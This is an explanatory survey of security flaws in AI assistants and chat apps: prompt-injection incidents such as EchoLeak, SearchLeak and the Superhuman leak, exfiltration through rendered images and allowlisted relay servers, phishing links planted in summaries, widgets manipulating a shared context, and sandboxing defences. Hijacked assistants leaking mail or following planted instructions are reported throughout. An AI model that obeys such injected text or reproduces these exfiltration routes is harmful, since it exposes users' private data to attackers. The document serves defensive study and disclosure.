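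Chrome has a setting that blocks content scripts from reading an extension's stored data directly. A content script that needs some of this data, such as the user's colour theme, can request it from the background script, which should return only items on a short list of harmless ones. HARPA AI shows why the list matters. It kept its data in a database that only the extension's own origin can open, but it also let content scripts request entries by message, so the attacker could request them too.

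Developers should also keep that list short. Sider gave its content scripts the API key so that they could check whether a model was available. The background script could have made this check without sending the key to a process that an attacker might control.

Protecting the user's request is harder, because even a genuine request reaches the model with text from web pages. BrowserOS and Nanobrowser use a planner to write a plan and a navigator to choose each click or other action. Lee and colleagues kept page text away from the planner and added a second model that compares each proposed action with the user's request, the plan and the earlier actions.

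In tests on 100 web tasks with planted instructions, this guardrail cut the attacks' success rate from 89% to zero in BrowserOS and from 52% to zero in Nanobrowser. In BrowserOS, keeping page text from the planner stopped 85 of the 100 attempts, and the second model blocked the other 15.

The zeros are encouraging, but every attack in the test tried to make the agent open a web address, and the researchers did not report attacks tailored to the second model. Unlike the origin check, a model's judgement gives no guarantee. The guardrail also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that BrowserOS completed from 20% to 14%. The researchers call this decrease modest, but it is almost a third of the tasks BrowserOS could do before. In one failed task, the user wanted to open a trending forum post and subscribe to it. When the planner had access to the page, it saw that the posts were sorted by "Hot"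 and picked a suitable one, but without access it named a different post. Nanobrowser's planner had never used page text, and its success rate hardly changed.

### What an assistant adds to a malicious extension

Unit 42 acknowledges that security specialists often consider attacks by extensions uninteresting because the victim must first install the extension. Someone who has installed a malicious one is in trouble with or without an AI assistant, since an extension with access to every site can already read the user's mail and act in the user's accounts. This objection does not apply to ShadowPrompt or to the attacks by Lee and colleagues, which needed only a website, but it is stronger against ClaudeBleed and BragJack.

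But many extensions have access to only a few sites, and an assistant can greatly extend their reach. An extension limited to claude.ai should be able to harm only what the user does there, but through ClaudeBleed it could also act in Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub. Users and store reviewers judge an extension partly by the permissions it requests, and in this case they would have learned little from those permissions about the harm it could do.

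An assistant can also give an extension access to things outside the browser. In *ThisBash Escape*, Weizman agrees that a malicious extension is already a serious compromise, but argues that its permission to use a website should not let it run commands on a computer. He found that this could happen through Claude Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks from a phone or browser to Claude's desktop app. An extension that controlled claude.ai could make the desktop app run a program, even on another computer signed in to the same account, so an extension on an employee's home computer might reach a work laptop. Weizman's test only opened a calculator, but an attacker could have run something harmful.

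Anthropic acknowledged the report as valid and planned to retire Dispatch by the end of October 2026. Weizman says other Claude features also let a web session direct an agent on the user's machine, so retiring one feature doesn't remove the underlying problem.

The assistant also saves the attacker from writing code for each site, which an ordinary malicious extension needs. It can find the right document or button by itself and write a plausible email, as Nanobrowser did.

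Users can reduce the risk by installing few extensions and choosing them carefully, but Unit 42 has seen attackers buy or hijack legitimate extensions and send malicious updates to existing users. An assistant's developers therefore have to assume that any other extension in the browser may become malicious.

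## Can attacker-shaped output leak data from the assistant's own window?

Attacker-shaped output can leak data from the assistant's own window, even if the attacker has no script or extension there. A chat app shows conversations on the vendor's own website, where outsiders' scripts do not run, but a hostile email or web page can still influence the model's reply. When the app displays that reply, the browser may contact other servers. If the address it contacts contains private text, the request sends that text out of the app.

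### How a reply sends data

Models usually write their replies in Markdown, a notation that marks headings, lists, links and images with ordinary characters. The chat app's renderer converts the Markdown into HTML and adds it to the page, where the browser treats it like any other content. The browser follows a link only when the user clicks it, but it requests an image file from the address in the reply as soon as the image appears in the page.

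An address can hold almost any text after the server's name, and websites commonly log the addresses that browsers request, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains. Suppose a planted instruction leads a mail assistant to add an image to its summary, and the image's address contains the subject line of a private email. Once the browser requests the image, the attacker can read the subject line in the server's log. The image may be a single pixel that the user never notices. The same-origin policy allows such requests.

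The renderer should therefore treat a reply as untrusted, even though it comes from the vendor's own model. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, calls failing to do so improper output handling. It advises checking model output as carefully as text that a stranger has typed into a form. For a chat app, this mainly means sanitising the reply by removing or disabling anything that could run code or contact another server.

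### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and Teams chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can send an employee an email. In January 2025 the research group Aim Labs found that a single email could make Copilot send private data out of the company. The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, became known as EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes four defences that should have stopped it:

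- A classifier checked incoming text for prompt injections, to keep them from reaching the model. The email read like a request to its human recipient, so the classifier let it through.
- A filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's replies. It recognised the usual Markdown notation for a link but missed a less common one.
- The same filtering applied to outside images and had the same gap.
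- A content security policy (CSP) limited the servers from which the page could load images. The browser duly refused to request an image from the attacker's server.

The CSP's list had 29 different entries, 11 of which covered every host under a domain. One of these covered a Teams service that fetches web addresses on request. The image in Copilot's reply pointed to this service, so the CSP allowed the browser to load it. The service then contacted the attacker's server with the private text in the address. The CSP couldn't block this second request because it governs only requests the browser makes, and this one came from Microsoft's servers. Aim Labs had first found a similar route through SharePoint, but it required the user to accept an invitation.

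Copilot normally names its sources, but the email also led it to leave that email off the list. The user would have seen at most a broken image, with nothing to connect it to an outsider's message.

The user did not have to click anything or open the email, but did have to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email. Aim Labs made this likely by having the email cover many everyday office topics. Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click vulnerability in a major AI application, distinguishing it from earlier attacks in which the user had to direct the chatbot to hostile material or the attacker could get only very limited data. Whether EchoLeak was first depends on the definition, since the security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported a zero-click leak through images in ChatGPT in 2023, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations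 in New Paper*.

Ravia also proposes a new term, "LLM scope violation", for outside text that makes a model use private data. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, a comment on Ravia's post, the software developer Willison (2025) sees no need for a new term because a dozen products had already had the same kind of leak. Willison seems right that the mechanism isn't new. EchoLeak is more unusual for the number of safeguards that failed in a row, each for a different reason.

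Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and found no sign that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft now strips the less common link notation and embedded images from incoming outside content. It also reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. These options restore a boundary but can make Copilot less useful, since a salesperson may well want it to read what a customer wrote.

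### Superhuman and SearchLeak

The email app Superhuman had a CSP too, and in December 2025 the security company PromptArmor found a way around it. A user asked the app's assistant to summarise the last hour's mail, which included an unopened hostile email. The assistant's reply contained an image with a URL on docs.google.com, which the CSP allowed. Google Forms runs on the same host and accepts answers contained in a URL, so when the browser requested the image, it submitted the user's mail to the attacker's form. According to PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, one reply could leak parts of more than 40 emails.

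PromptArmor reported this on a Friday night. Superhuman switched off the affected features on Monday, released a first fix the next day, and released more before the disclosure on 12 January 2026. Some of the fixes were for other products. The company's web assistant, Superhuman Go, loaded images directly from an attacker's server, so an attack on it did not need an approved address.

SearchLeak, which Varonis disclosed in June 2026, was another vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, this time in its enterprise search. The victim had to click one link, which led to Microsoft's real website. Copilot treated the search text in the link as an instruction, searched the victim's mail, and put what it found into the address of an image.

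To prevent this, Microsoft displayed any HTML in a reply as plain text, so an image would appear as code instead of loading. But Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) found that this safeguard ran only once the reply was complete. Copilot, like most assistants, streams its replies, showing them piece by piece as the model writes. During streaming, the page briefly contained the raw HTML, and the browser requested the image before the safeguard ran.

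The CSP should have been the last defense, but it allowed requests to Bing, whose image search fetches pictures from any address. Bing's servers contacted the attacker's server, just as the Teams service had in EchoLeak. Bing was already on the list of approved servers that Aim Labs published in 2025, so Microsoft had closed one relay but left another on the list.

Varonis demonstrated the theft of an email's subject line, which matters because many services put login codes there. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, and rated it critical. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports more moderate numerical scores of 6.5 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database.

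Notion's assistant had a similar timing problem, according to hapticpaper's *Notion AI* (2026), which summarises another PromptArmor report. The assistant asked users whether they trusted an outside address before it finalised an edit, but the browser had already loaded the image by then, so the data leaked even if the user answered no.

### Why approved servers are not enough

A CSP checks the name of the server that the browser contacts, but it cannot control what that server does with the request. The table shows five cases in which attackers could use a server that the vendor had approved.

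| Product | Approved server | Why approval did not help |
|---|---|---|
| Google Bard (2023) | Any Google host | Google lets users run their own programs on one of them |
| Salesforce Agentforce (2025) | A domain in the company's policy | Its registration had expired, and researchers bought it |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, EchoLeak (2025) | Any Teams host | A Teams service fetched other addresses on request |
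| Superhuman (2026) | Google Docs | Google Forms stored the data it received |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, SearchLeak (2026) | Any Bing host | Bing's image search fetched other addresses on request |

Willison describes the Bard case in *Hacking Google Bard* and the Salesforce case in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, a collection of notes on such leaks. Salesforce corrected its policy and then stopped its assistant from producing links to untrusted domains.

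Allowlists for an agent's own connections, outside any web page, have the same weakness. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only certain domains, but these included Anthropic's own API, where an attacker with an account could receive the user's files. By default, Google's coding tool Antigravity allowed connections to a website designed to record incoming requests.

In EchoLeak, Superhuman and SearchLeak, the CSP did block the direct route, so the researchers had to find a relay. But relays are common on the domains of large companies, which run hundreds of services under a few domain names. A developer who approves a domain has to consider every service that runs there, including any added later.

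### Fake warnings in real replies

An attacker can also harm the user without taking any data from the conversation. Permiso, another security company, placed hostile text on a page on the code-sharing site GitHub and used a Firefox menu to ask ChatGPT to summarise the page. ChatGPT wrote an accurate summary but added a notice that a new device had joined the user's account, with a link to a site the attacker chose. Permiso's *ChatGPhish* reports that the link was clickable and that nothing showed it had come from the page. The same text worked on an ordinary web page that Permiso hosted, and Permiso does not blame Firefox.

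The user can't tell who wrote the output, as with the fake sidebars that extensions draw, but here the window and the assistant are both real. People who have learned to distrust links in emails may not distrust links in a summary they requested.

A second version displayed a QR code in the reply. The user scans it with a phone, so the computer's browser never checks the destination, and the company's web filters may not either. Because ChatGPT loaded the image automatically, the attacker's server also learned the user's IP address, some browser details and when the reply appeared. Permiso's demonstrations did not send out text from the conversation.

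Permiso reported the problem to OpenAI on 29 April 2026. OpenAI first replied that it could not reproduce it, then classified a more detailed report as "not applicable" and finally as a duplicate of an earlier one. It did not say whether it planned a change. Expert Insights asked the company for comment, and its article *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page* (2026) includes no reply.

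In its January 2026 post on links, OpenAI promises only to stop URLs from quietly leaking a user's data. It says this does not guarantee that a page is trustworthy or that a site won't try to manipulate the user. A phishing link that an attacker wrote in advance contains no private data, so a check for private data would not block it.

A similar trick worked on the agentic browser BrowserOS, where a summary of a hostile article persuaded users to approve a request for access. The Hacker News (2026) reports that version 0.32.0 fixed it. Sanitising alone does little against this deception, since the false notice can be plain text. Showing each link's full address and the page it came from would help more, as would keeping real account warnings out of the chat so that users learn never to expect them there.

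### Blocking, relaying or cleaning images

The simplest protection against image leaks is to load no images from the web. Microsoft did this for Bing Chat in May 2023, after Rehberger reported a leak there. OpenAI offers the same protection in its optional *Lockdown Mode*, in which ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary replies or retrieve them from the web. The mode also restricts browsing to stored copies of pages and turns off deep research and agent mode. Users can still upload images and generate new ones.

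Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, likes Lockdown Mode because fixed rules enforce it, rather than another model that an attacker might also fool. Willison adds that the mode's existence implies ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker. In *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, OpenAI says most users do not need the mode. It also warns that data may still leak through connected apps or newly discovered techniques, and that hostile text in an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong.

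A vendor that wants to keep images can fetch them through its own server, or proxy. This hides the user's IP address from the attacker, which would have stopped the tracking that Permiso demonstrated. But a proxy that fetches whatever address the model writes is another relay like those at Teams and Bing. To be safe, the proxy must serve only images, such as image search results, whose addresses were fixed before the model read anything private. The vendor has to fetch and store these images, and the model cannot add others. In related advice, PromptArmor told Notion to make sure nobody could use its image server to redirect requests elsewhere.

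Sanitising preserves more of the reply but is easier to get wrong. The filter in the EchoLeak case looked for patterns in the Markdown, but Markdown has several ways to write the same image. A renderer can avoid this problem by converting the Markdown to HTML first and then checking each element against a short list of permitted ones, because every way of writing an image produces the same element. It must do this before the elements enter the page. For a streamed reply, the app has to hold back each link or image until it has received and checked the whole address, which adds a short delay.

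Narrow CSP lists are a sensible second layer of defence in case the sanitiser fails. Varonis recommends reviewing every approved domain that fetches addresses supplied by users. Developers can also list exact hosts instead of whole domains and remove any they no longer own. The drawback is that a feature that loads images from a new server will not work until someone updates the list.

### Addresses that the model writes

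An app can instead refuse addresses that nobody had published before the conversation, because most of these leaks require the model to compose a new address with private text in it.

OpenAI runs a crawler that records public web addresses and has no access to users' conversations. Before ChatGPT loads an address automatically, it looks for that exact address in the crawler's index. If the address is missing, ChatGPT tries another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. OpenAI rejected a list of trusted sites partly because trusted sites often redirect visitors elsewhere. It also expected such a list to cause so many false alarms that people would click through them. OpenAI calls its index check Safe Url and also applies it to searches and page visits.

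Anthropic has a stricter rule for the tool that lets Claude fetch web pages. Claude may use only addresses that the user entered or that a search returned, not ones it composes itself. Until July 2026 it could also follow links in pages it had fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul showed that a hostile site could offer many links and learn the user's name, home city and employer from the ones Claude chose. Anthropic said it had already found the problem itself, and it fixed it by no longer accepting links from fetched pages. The fix makes Claude less useful for browsing, since it cannot simply click through a website.

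Any such rule can still leak data, because even if every address is public, the choice of address conveys information. A choice among N addresses can carry up to log₂ N bits. With 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, each request can reveal about five bits, or one character. Embrace The Red notes that OpenAI acknowledges this channel, and suggests that an agent should not visit the same address twice in a session. This would slow the leak but not end it. Still, a few characters at a time are much less useful to an attacker than 40 emails in one reply.

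Rehberger also worried that not every team at OpenAI would adopt the check, which had earlier been missing from the company's Mac and iPhone apps. In April 2026 PromptArmor found that OpenAI's Codex, an agent for coding and office work, could leak mail through an image and a Google Form, as Superhuman had. The image's address was new and contained private text, so the check evidently did not apply there. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by the time it was disclosed in May, according to PromptArmor's *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data*.

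### Requests from outside the chat page

A chat app's CSP and sanitiser protect only the page they apply to, and assistants increasingly write elsewhere. Slack and Telegram may fetch any link in a message to show a preview, so an assistant that answers there can leak data through an ordinary link that nobody clicks. PromptArmor found that the agent OpenClaw was exposed this way by default when used through Telegram. Willison (2024) points out in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* that an app can tell Slack not to preview links in its messages. Users then have to open a link to see what it is, which seems a small loss.

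Email has the same problem. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to its own user's inbox without approval, presumably because this looked harmless. But the messages could contain external images, which loaded when the user opened the email. The image requests could leak data, including links that let anyone download the user's files.

An assistant can sometimes leak data without any output being rendered. Superhuman's mail assistant could open any web address to answer a question, so it could put private mail into an address and request that address directly. Only restricting the assistant's own network access helps in that case.

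### What the tests measured

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) ran 480 trials in which an agent able to make web requests summarised a hostile page. The agent leaked data in about 89% of them. In 95% of the successful attacks, a check of the final reply found nothing wrong, because the reply was a normal summary and the leak had happened in a separate request. Defences in the prompt helped little, but domain restrictions and redirect checks were much more effective. The researchers used a small open model and placed the secret directly in its context, so the 89% figure shouldn't be taken as an estimate for commercial products. The comparison between defences is more useful, although the record of approved servers above suggests that a domain list works less well against an attacker who looks for a relay.

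Instructions to the model can prevent leaks, but their effect can depend on the wording. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), a policy that forbade revealing a secret "in any form" reduced leaks from 31.9% to zero, while a policy that named specific behaviours without this general clause let 48.8% through. A separate detector caught every variant of the attack without a false alarm. It performed much better than Microsoft's classifier did against EchoLeak, but it was tested only on a fixed set of variants.

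In the same study, ChatGPT leaked data in none of 48 trials, while a model without the product around it leaked in up to 100%. The researchers could not determine which part of ChatGPT made the difference. Zero leaks in 48 trials is also statistically compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 6%, which would fall short of the standard set by Willison, who argues that "99% is a failing grade" in security.

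## How are AI-generated code and third-party interfaces kept apart from the chat that shows them?

A chat page cannot rely on sanitising when a reply contains code that has to run, because sanitising removes scripts. Claude can write a working calculator or dashboard, and both Claude and ChatGPT can show interfaces from outside companies, such as a map of hotels. If the chat page ran their scripts itself, the scripts would have the page's origin and could read the user's conversations and send requests to the chat vendor as the user.

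The chat client 5ire had a flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-22792. It displayed untrusted HTML without sanitising it properly. According to PointGuard AI, scripts in that HTML could reach the client's privileged functions and eventually run commands on the user's computer. PointGuard AI reports a patch and no confirmed attacks. To avoid depending on a sanitiser, larger vendors run such code in frames with a separate origin.

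### Why there are two frames

When the developer Barthelet (2026), in *Why MCP and ChatGPT Apps Use Double Iframes*, inspected ChatGPT's page, he found that each app was in a frame inside another frame. He explains the design by going through the simpler ones:

- The chat page could put the app's HTML directly into a single frame. The frame would then have the chat page's origin and content security policy (CSP). ChatGPT's policy runs only scripts with the right nonce, so the app's scripts would not start. If OpenAI relaxed the policy, the app could read the data that ChatGPT stores in the browser.
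- A sandbox could give that frame an opaque origin. This protects the chat, but the app can no longer use cookies or the browser's storage.
- The frame could load the app from its developer's own server. The app would have its own origin, but the chat page's CSP would have to list every developer's domain.
- The vendor could serve every app's HTML from a second domain that it controls. This works, but the vendor has to run a service that delivers other people's code, which may be too much for a small company.

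In a two-frame setup, the outer frame loads a small standard page, the loader, from a separate domain. The chat page sends the app's HTML to the loader, which places it in the inner frame. The app then has the loader's origin instead of the chat's. The vendor can serve the loader from a different subdomain for each app, so that apps cannot read each other's stored data.

The loader frame and the inner frame that holds the app usually share an origin, so the same-origin policy does not protect the loader from the app. In *Confused ChatGPT*, Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) found this arrangement in ChatGPT, where only the sandbox attribute separates the two frames. Vendors should therefore keep no secrets in the loader. OpenClaw documents a stricter version for its own agent, in which the inner frame has an opaque origin.

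ChatGPT's sandbox writes the app's CSP into the frame as an HTML tag, according to a developer's forum post, *Setting the document's base URI violates the following CSP directive*. In *Can JavaScript Escape a CSP Meta Tag Inside an Iframe?*, Willison (2026) found that the policy stayed in force in Chromium and Firefox even after the app's scripts removed the tag or replaced the document. But his test frame had an opaque origin, so the result does not cover an app that can also change its loader.

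### Claude's artifacts

An artifact is a web page that Claude writes and the user opens on claude.ai. According to an interview with Anthropic staff that Willison quotes in *How Anthropic built Artifacts*, the hardest part of building the feature was making a robust sandbox for the model's code. The claude.ai page loads each artifact from a sandboxed subdomain of claudeusercontent.com. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Artifacts* reports that every artifact on the web has its own subdomain, so artifacts cannot read each other.

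Anthropic sets the content security policy (CSP), and neither Claude nor the user can add a domain to it. For artifacts made with Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic says the policy lets the page load fonts from Google and scripts from five public hosts of JavaScript libraries, but no outside images. The page's scripts can connect only to the artifact's own origin and Google's font servers. *Anthropic Brings Live Shareable Artifacts to Claude Code* reports that the policy was stricter when the feature launched in 2026 and allowed no outside scripts or fonts.

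In August 2026, Pluto Security published a test in which an artifact tried to contact an outside server in five ways, including an image request and a WebSocket connection. The browser blocked all five. This is good evidence, but the policy Pluto Security recorded did not yet include the five script hosts, and the test did not cover navigation, which CSP restricts poorly.

An artifact can still show live data through connectors, which link a Claude account to services such as GitHub. Claude declares which connectors the page uses when it publishes the page. The page sends its request to claude.ai, which asks the viewer for permission and then uses the viewer's own account. The page never receives a password or access token. When Pluto Security had a colleague without a calendar connector open such a page, the colleague could not reach the author's calendar. A page may also offer buttons that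 post messages or change records through the viewer's account, so anyone who approves its connectors is trusting its author.

The documented functions do not let an artifact's code write to the conversation, but people can do so through comments. Colleagues can comment on a shared artifact, and anyone with editing rights can send a comment to Claude. Anthropic says Claude may read the comment and reply without asking the user first, depending on the user's permission settings.

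The weakness Pluto Security found was in the content of the pages, because Anthropic's server published whatever HTML it received. In 10 of 85 attempts, a hostile setup guide led Claude to copy made-up credentials into a hidden part of an artifact and publish it. New artifacts are private and Claude had no way to make one public, so the credentials would leak only if the user shared the page. Pluto Security advises users to check a page, including any hidden parts, before publishing it.

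### Interfaces from outside developers

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Apps in October 2025, along with the Apps SDK, a toolkit for developers. The apps use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. An app's interface in the chat is called a component or widget.

In November 2025, MCP maintainers at OpenAI and Anthropic, together with the creators of an earlier project, proposed MCP Apps, a shared standard for widgets (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The extension launched in January 2026. OpenAI's *Reference* now tells developers to start with the shared standard and use OpenAI's own functions only for extra features.

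The specification *SEP-1865* (Salomon, Yosef and colleagues, 2025) requires a chat app that runs as a web page to put widgets behind a loader with a different origin. Widgets can connect only to outside domains that their developers declare. The chat app may impose tighter limits but must not allow an undeclared domain.

Claude derives each app's subdomain from a hash of the developer's server address. If an app declares a subdomain that does not match, Claude shows an error instead of the app, according to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting MCP Apps*. This stops one developer from claiming another's origin and reading what the other developer's app has stored.

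| | Claude artifacts | Apps SDK components in ChatGPT | MCP Apps standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving origin | A subdomain of claudeusercontent.com for each artifact | web-sandbox.oaiusercontent.com by default; published apps need an origin of their own | Any origin except the chat page's; Claude uses subdomains of claudemcpcontent.com |
| Sandbox flags | Not listed in the documentation; scripts run, but the page cannot start downloads | Not listed in OpenAI's reference | allow-scripts and allow-same-origin for the loader; no allow-downloads |
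| CSP | The same fixed policy for every artifact | Built from declared domains; no frames inside the widget by default | No outside connections or resources by default; declared domains added |
| Who declares the domains | Anthropic | The app's developer | The app's developer; the chat app may restrict them further |
| Messages to the chat app | Connector calls and downloads | Call tools, post messages, open links, upload or select files | Call tools, post messages, update the model's context, open links, download files |

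The CSP gives less protection when the developer writes the list of allowed servers. An artifact's policy keeps the page from sending data even to its own author, but a widget's policy normally allows the developer's servers, so it does not protect the user from a dishonest developer. It still limits where an attacker who injects code into an honest developer's widget can send data, and reviewers can use it to see which servers the widget uses.

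Vendors can add their own conditions. OpenAI requires developers to justify embedding other pages in a widget, and it may review their apps for longer. In Anthropic's directory, only apps with a "Verified" listing may embed websites.

### From the tool's reply to the screen

Suppose a user has connected a hotel-booking app and asks for a room in Tokyo. Under the MCP Apps standard, the widget reaches the screen like this:

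1. When the user connected the app, the developer's server sent the chat app a list of its tools. The entry for the hotel search names an HTML template for the results, which the chat app can fetch and inspect in advance.
2. The model chooses the search tool and writes its arguments, here the city and the dates. The chat app sends them to the developer's server.
3. The chat page opens the loader in the outer frame and sends it the template. The loader puts the template in the inner frame and applies the CSP. This can happen while the server is still searching.
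4. The widget sends a message to start the connection. The chat page answers with display settings, which can include the colour theme, language and time zone.
5. The chat page sends the widget the model's arguments and then the server's reply. The widget draws the list of hotels.

The server's reply can contain text, structured data and metadata. Under the standard, the structured data is for the widget and does not enter the model's context. In ChatGPT, however, the structured data also goes to the model, and only the metadata is kept out. A developer who follows the standard may therefore give the model more data than intended.

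### What the developer receives by design

The widget has a different origin from the chat page, so it cannot read the conversation and receives only what the chat page sends it through postMessage.

But the model draws its arguments from the conversation. If the user mentioned a recent operation earlier, the model might search for a hotel with a lift near a hospital. This could be what the user wants, but it also reveals something about the user's health to the hotel company. A stricter frame would not prevent this, because the chat app sends the arguments to the developer's server whether or not a widget appears. The developer can then store them or pass them on. ChatGPT can also send the server the user's approximate location and anonymised identifiers for the user and the conversation, which let the developer link several requests from one chat.

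When a tool needs the user's approval to run, ChatGPT does not give the widget the tool call's arguments until the user approves. The MCP Apps standard lets chat apps send a widget unfinished arguments while the model is still writing them, so the widget can start drawing early. A chat app that did this before asking for approval could disclose the data in those arguments to the widget even if the user then refused the call.

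### What a widget can still do

A widget can draw anything inside its frame, including a copy of the chat's messages or a fake login form. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge this and advise chat apps to mark the edges of the frame clearly. But their standard also lets a developer ask for no visible border and a widget ask to fill the whole screen, though the chat app can refuse both requests. ChatGPT also lets a widget open a ChatGPT dialog box containing the developer's content, which makes it harder for users to tell who wrote the text.

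Vendors control links more tightly. Before a widget opens an outside page, Claude shows the destination and asks the user to confirm, as Anthropic's *Opening external links from MCP Apps* explains. Apps in Anthropic's directory can list trusted destinations that open without confirmation. Claude may also refuse to open a link while another approval request is waiting. ChatGPT shows a similar warning unless the developer has declared the destination. In *Verifying URLs used in apps*, a developer complains that the warning adds unnecessary friction, and a reply explains how to declare a link.

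A widget can also ask the chat app to call tools on the widget developer's server, for example to refresh the list of hotels. The chat app may require the user's approval for such calls, but the standard does not make this mandatory. OpenClaw rechecks the widget's permission to read data after the server responds, so the widget does not receive the data if the user has withdrawn permission in the meantime.

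A widget's most far-reaching power is writing to the conversation. It can post a message, which the standard labels as coming from the user, and add background text that the model will read on its next turn. The chat app may ask for consent to the message and may display the background text, but the standard requires neither. The model may therefore receive a developer's words as the user's request, even when the browser correctly isolates the widget from the chat page.

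### Apps that influence one another

Wang, Jha and Lin showed how one ChatGPT app can misuse this power against another. Text from the user and every connected app goes into one shared context, with no record of which app wrote what. In their main example, a malicious app posts a message about hotels. When the user later asks for a hotel in Tokyo, the model sends a legitimate booking app a search for Osaka. The booking app runs that search correctly, so the user sees real hotels in the wrong city.

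The malicious app cannot call the booking app's tools, but the model can, so this is another confused deputy problem. In a second version of the attack, the model used an honest app's tools without any request from the user. All six ChatGPT models in the study followed the planted instructions. Wang, Jha and Lin also found undocumented options that gave an app's message more authority with the model and hid the message from the user.

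The user has to connect the malicious app first, and OpenAI reviews apps before it lists them. But an app can fetch the text of its messages from its developer's server, so the developer can change that text after the review. The catalogue grew from 122 apps in December 2025 to 888 in May 2026. Of these, 75 used the function that posts messages, and the examples the researchers checked by hand were harmless. One language-learning app prompts the model for a review sentence after each quiz. None of the outside apps whose code they could analyse used the undocumented options.

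The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI, but the undocumented options still worked when they published the study in June 2026. As a stopgap, they propose that OpenAI remove these options and label each message with the name of the app that sent it. Removing the message function altogether would break many apps without solving the problem, because replies from an app's tools also enter the shared context.

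A more thorough solution would give each app its own context, containing only a summary of what the user wants from that app. A planted message would then stay in that context unless it passed a check on the way back to the main conversation. This check is the weak point, because only a model can judge what an app's answer means, and the answer may manipulate that model too. Wang, Jha and Lin suggest that developers declare what each result is for, for example that a list of hotels is only for display. A checker could then reject text that did something else. This would probably work best for results with a fixed format, such as names and prices.

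The study covered only ChatGPT. The MCP Apps standard allows similar messages in other chat apps, including Claude, but the evidence on how Claude handles them comes from documentation rather than testing.

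## Can browsers enforce origin rules on the assistant itself?

Browsers can enforce origin rules on an assistant because ordinary browser code decides which pages the model reads and carries out its clicks. Choosing a rule is hard because forbidding every transfer between sites makes an assistant much less useful, while a looser rule must distinguish the transfers a user wants from those a hostile page triggers. Researchers and browser makers have proposed several such rules since late 2025, and Chrome has built part of one.

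### One origin at a time

Trail of Bits proposes the strictest rule. The browser keeps a list of the origins that have contributed to the current chat. Each page the assistant loads adds its origin, and each attached file counts as an origin of its own. The list then determines what the assistant may request:

- If the list is empty, the assistant may send requests anywhere.
- If it contains one origin, the assistant may send requests only to that origin.
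- If it contains several, the assistant may send none, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model's output.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to put a recipe's ingredients into a supermarket basket. Opening the recipe adds its site to the list of origins, and the browser then blocks the assistant from opening the supermarket's site. If the user instead shares both pages from open tabs, the list contains two origins and the browser blocks all requests, including the one to add the ingredients to the basket. If the user asks the assistant to find a recipe, the search itself causes the problem. Trail of Bits treats a web search as content from several origins, so the assistant could describe the results but not open any of them.

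The user can still copy the ingredients by hand into a new chat and ask the assistant to shop for them. Text the user types adds no origin to the list, so the supermarket is the only one on it. This is safe because the user chose what to copy, but the assistant saves them little work.

In return, the rule guarantees, without relying on a model's judgement, that once text from two sites is in the chat, no request can carry it out. But if a hostile page is the only origin on the list, the assistant may still send it whatever the user has typed in the chat. The rule also doesn't help when attacker and victim share an origin, as they did in the Instagram case. And the list would have to cover the assistant's memory of earlier chats, or yesterday's bank balance could enter today's chat without a label.

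Trail of Bits presents the rule as a long-term idea that needs more research. For the short term, it suggests running the assistant's tools in a separate browser without the user's cookies. This keeps a hijacked assistant out of the user's mailbox, but it also means the user has to log in again before the assistant can open the mailbox for a legitimate task.

### Chrome's origin sets

Google chose a looser rule for Gemini in Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains the choice with almost the same task, in which an agent collects ingredients on one site and fills a shopping cart on another. The agent has to work across sites to do this, but if it can visit any site, an attacker who hijacks it can in effect bypass site isolation.

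Chrome's design keeps two sets of origins for each session: read-only origins, whose pages the agent may read, and read-writable origins, where it may also click and type. In the recipe task, the recipe site would be read-only and the supermarket read-writable. A hostile recipe page could still influence what goes into the basket, but it could not get the agent to type the user's address into a form on the recipe site.

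The main model, called the planner, reads pages and proposes the next step. If the step needs a new origin, a gating function checks whether that origin is relevant to the user's task. The gating function never receives text from web pages, so a page cannot give it instructions directly. Chrome adds the origin and opens the page only after the gating function approves. The same check applies when a page sends the tab to a new origin. The planner can use pages that the user has explicitly shared, but it can't add further origins without approval.

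In Chrome's design, the browser also withholds from the model the content of any frame whose origin is outside the sets. An unrelated advertisement in a frame on the recipe page therefore couldn't instruct the assistant, which addresses the case that worried Roesner and Kohlbrenner most.

An approved origin could still receive private text inside a web address. Chrome therefore lets the model compose only known public addresses, and it enforces this with a fixed check instead of a model. OpenAI's index of public addresses works on the same principle.

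A second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, approves or vetoes each action the planner chooses. It receives only metadata about the action, not the page's content. After a veto, the planner gets feedback and can try again, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user. The critic can catch harmful actions on a permitted site, which the origin sets would let through. It is not fully shielded from page text, because the planner choosing the action has read the page and may already be following an attacker's instructions.

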